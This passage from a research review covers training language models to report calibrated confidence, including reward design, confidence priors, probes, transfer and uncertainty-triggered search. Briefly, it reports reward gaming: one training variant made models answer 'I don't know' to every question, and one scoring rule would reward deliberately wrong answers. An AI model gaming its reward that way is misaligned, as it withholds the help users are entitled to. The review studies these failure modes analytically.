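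| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18. The model probably learned two values because, for about 85% of the training questions, its answers had been either always right or never right. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, a drop nearly identical to the one in the first attempt. The first attempt had excluded wrong answers, so learning them is unlikely to be the main cause.

### A reward for being right and reporting truthfully

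Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model gains nothing by stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence, as in the Brier score. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = y − (q − y)²

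At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose it can choose between two answers with chances of 0.6 and 0.3 of being right. If it reports those chances truthfully, its expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09. Reporting 0.9 for the first answer would reduce its expected reward from 0.36 to 0.27.

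Without the reward for correctness, the model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise even with that reward if another proper scoring rule replaces the squared error. The logarithmic score, for example, has no limit on its penalty. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer.

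Their reward does give a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions. If the model reports its confidence truthfully, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under the ordinary reward, either increase would add 0.1.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. After answering, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

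| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

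With the ordinary reward, the model's ECE equalled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, as would be expected if it claimed to be certain of nearly every answer. Adding the confidence term greatly improved calibration and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on HotpotQA.

The written analysis contributed less to calibration than the reward did. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and it used less than half as many tokens. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness reduced that model's ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

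After training on mathematics, a separate classifier had a higher AUROC on mathematics problems (0.78) than the model trained with the new reward (0.67). Fine-tuning the model on 500 example analyses before reinforcement learning also raised its AUROC to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

### Confidence values that a model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. Wang and colleagues found that, before training with confidence rewards, three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. They call this initial tendency a confidence prior.

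Suppose the accurate confidence for a question is 30%, but the model states 30% in only one of every 50 attempts. The researchers used groups of eight attempts per question, so about 85% of groups would contain no attempt that states 30%, and training could not reward that value in those groups. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for a confidence value shrinks in proportion to how often the model states it. In Cacioli's first experiment, the model similarly had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from.

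Qwen3-8B's confidence still clustered at a few high values after it was trained with the reward from Damani and colleagues. On MinervaMath, a set of hard problems, its average confidence was 23 percentage points above its accuracy.

Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model to give it more varied habits. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model succeeded 60% of the time, a right answer had a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. They then chose the same number of examples for each target value. The model learned to state low confidence after wrong answers, but learned to imitate the reasoning only from right ones.

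| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The extra stage also improved both measures for four other kinds of confidence reward. Its benefit is better supported than the proposed explanation. Wang and colleagues say that AUROC failed to rise during reinforcement learning because the model explored so few values, but in their benchmark results it rose from 0.719 to 0.824 without the extra stage. Exploring so few values limited what the model learned, but it still learned to rank its answers better.

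### Accuracy nearby, concentration elsewhere

A model could predict its accuracy well by remembering which topics it is good at, or by detecting how strongly it favours one answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in ten small open models. They tested the models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with four or ten options per question, covering medicine, arithmetic, and science and other academic subjects.

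For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the right option, which they treated as its true accuracy. They also measured how concentrated the probabilities were, whichever option the model favoured:

concentration = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here M is the number of options and pⱼ is the probability of option j. Concentration is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

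The researchers then added a probe and a small set of trainable weights to a copy of each model. They trained these to predict the original model's accuracy on a question before it answered. For testing, they held out whole topics, such as philosophy, ophthalmology and multiplication by a single digit.

On the held-out topics, the trained predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. Some of this gain may come from reading the prediction from a probe instead of asking the model for a percentage. The predictions also followed different things in different subjects, as these correlations for Qwen3.5-9B show.

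| Held-out questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, four options | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, four options | 0.99 | 0.84 |

Across the ten models, predictions on the academic and medical questions correlated more closely with concentration than with accuracy, by 0.12 on average. On arithmetic, they correlated more closely with accuracy, by 0.27. The held-out arithmetic questions closely resembled the training questions, while ophthalmology differs much more from the medical topics used in training.

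Yax and colleagues evaluated every trained model on all five sets to test whether this similarity mattered. When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions followed accuracy on new arithmetic questions but followed concentration on academic and medical ones. The researchers also measured how similar each test question was to the nearest training questions. The less similar it was, the closer the predictions tended to be to concentration rather than accuracy.

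A knowledgeable model usually concentrates its probability on right answers, so concentration is often a useful guide to accuracy. But it cannot reveal an error that the model makes consistently. Suppose a model answers three questions, each with options A to D, and the right answer is always A.

| Question | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | True accuracy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
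| Firm misconception | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Uncertain topic | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

A prediction based on concentration would be equally high for the known fact and the misconception. A program that checked only low-confidence answers would therefore check the uncertain topic but not the misconception. Yax and colleagues found this pattern in the medical results, where the trained Qwen3.5-9B predicted high accuracy on many questions for which it reliably chose a wrong option.

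The order of learning also suggests that the models used two different signals. On the academic and medical sets, their predictions followed concentration early in training. Later, they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed concentration on held-out topics. The models had apparently learned how well they did on particular questions, which was little help in predicting their accuracy on new ones.

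The probe's position might have explained the result, because it sat at the end of the network, whose output directly determines the probabilities of the options. The researchers therefore repeated the training with a probe halfway through the network. The predictions still followed concentration on the academic and medical questions, so that result doesn't depend on reading the final output. On arithmetic, however, the advantage for accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.02.

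These models answered without written reasoning and made their predictions before answering. A model that reasons first might detect a mistake along the way, so the result may not extend to training like that of Damani and colleagues.

### What carries over to new questions

Park and colleagues found that training models on trivia made them better at judging whether they knew an answer, including on other trivia. Their training method makes copies of a model with small random changes to the weights and scores each copy. It then combines the changes, counting those from higher-scoring copies more heavily, and repeats the process. Each copy answers a question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it knows the answer. It earns one point for answering correctly and another if its claim matches the result. In a version that rewarded only the match, the models learned to say "I don't know"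 to every question.

The sensitivity (d′) of five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters rose from 0.04–0.64 before training to 0.89–1.02 after. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, also improved on questions from other sources.

| Test questions | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, used for training | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| FreebaseQA | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| NQ Open | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| WebQuestions | 0.39 | 0.66 |
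| Facts about invented events | 0.20 | 0.65 |

In the last test, the model first learned half of the answers about the invented events, then was trained to predict its own accuracy on ordinary trivia. Because the events were invented, familiarity from its original training could not explain the improvement. The improvement could still arise because a model's probabilities may be more concentrated on facts it has learned than on facts it has never seen. All five tests use short factual questions, so they show transfer to new facts more than to new kinds of task.

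Park and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on records of right and wrong answers. In Qwen2.5 3B, this reduced ECE from 73.3% to 2.1%, but d′ rose only from 0.29 to 0.41, compared with 1.02 for their own method. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because that method trained the model on the same yes-or-no question they used to measure d′.

Calibration transferred less well than ranking for the model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA. On the other six datasets, its AUROC was almost the same (0.68 against 0.69), but its ECE was seven times as high. On an unfamiliar subject, a model's confidence scores may still separate its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones without reflecting how hard the subject is overall. Recalibrating on the new subject could correct the calibration error. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, both calibration and ranking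 were worse outside mathematics.

### A score at the end or a marker along the way

Confidence stated after an answer cannot change the reasoning that produced the answer. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a model trained on factual questions. One states its confidence after answering, and the other writes a marker during its reasoning when it is unsure of something.

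For confidence at the end, they used the same reward as Damani and colleagues. ECE fell from 0.357 to 0.036, compared with 0.185 for temperature scaling. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%, though the paper reports 34.9% after training in another breakdown.

The reward for the marker depended on whether the final answer was right.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
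|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5 | −2 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

If the answer has probability p of being right and the marker doesn't change it, writing the marker earns 3.5p on average and leaving it out earns 5p − 2(1 − p). Writing the marker therefore earns more when p is below about 0.57. A model trained on this reward learns that fixed threshold, whereas a stated percentage lets each user choose their own.

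In Guo and colleagues' tests, the marker triggered a search for relevant text if a probe indicated that the search was needed. With the untrained model, this system flagged 15.1% of wrong answers, and 53.5% of its flags were on wrong answers. With the trained model, these figures rose to 88.2% and 83.2%. The markers appeared throughout the reasoning, so many came early enough for new information to affect the answer.

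### Did better confidence lead to better checking?

Guo and colleagues also tested both signals as triggers for searching. A system answered 2,500 questions from five datasets. When the signal triggered a search, the system answered again using what it found.

| When the system searched | Questions with a search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 25.9% |
| Always | 100% | 28.4% |
| DRAGIN, an earlier method | 76.8% | 32.7% |
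| Low stated confidence, untrained model | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| Low stated confidence, trained model | 48.1% | 41.6% |
| Uncertainty marker, trained model | 61.4% | 40.9% |

Choosing when to search matters because a search can turn a right answer into a wrong one. On TriviaQA, searching every time lowered accuracy from 54.8% to 43.0%. The system using trained confidence sensibly searched less often on TriviaQA (28.8% of questions) than on MuSiQue, a much harder set (76.8%). However, the table doesn't include a trained model that always searched, so some of the gain could come from the trained models making better use of the text they found.

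Better confidence estimates also helped programs select which answers to accept. Wang and colleagues had a program show only answers above a confidence threshold, which it set using labelled questions so that at most 10% of the answers shown would be wrong. On mathematics, the program could show 31.4% of the answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and 62.6% when the fine-tuning stage was added. On other subjects, even with a limit of 20% wrong, it could show none of the first model's answers and only 20.3% of the second's, compared with about 54.5% if the answers had been ranked perfectly.

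In these tests, an outside program turned the model's confidence into a decision. Park and colleagues found some evidence that training can also change the model's own choices. They told models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know an answer, an instruction not used in training. Qwen2.5 3B either answered correctly or declined when it would have been wrong on 78.1% of questions, up from 59.9%. This figure measures simple agreement, so it may overstate the improvement in judgement.

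These experiments provide less evidence about how a model decides to recheck its own work. Damani and colleagues' model could learn to report doubt but had no opportunity to act on it, because it stated its confidence only after its final answer. The prompt for HotpotQA also told it to describe possible errors without suggesting how to fix them.

Guo and colleagues' marker appeared before the final answer, so the model could have reconsidered after writing it. Training with the marker raised average accuracy from 17.7% to 28.5% without any searches. But the share of responses that ended with an answer in the required format also rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. That could account for much of the gain even if the model never corrected a mistake.
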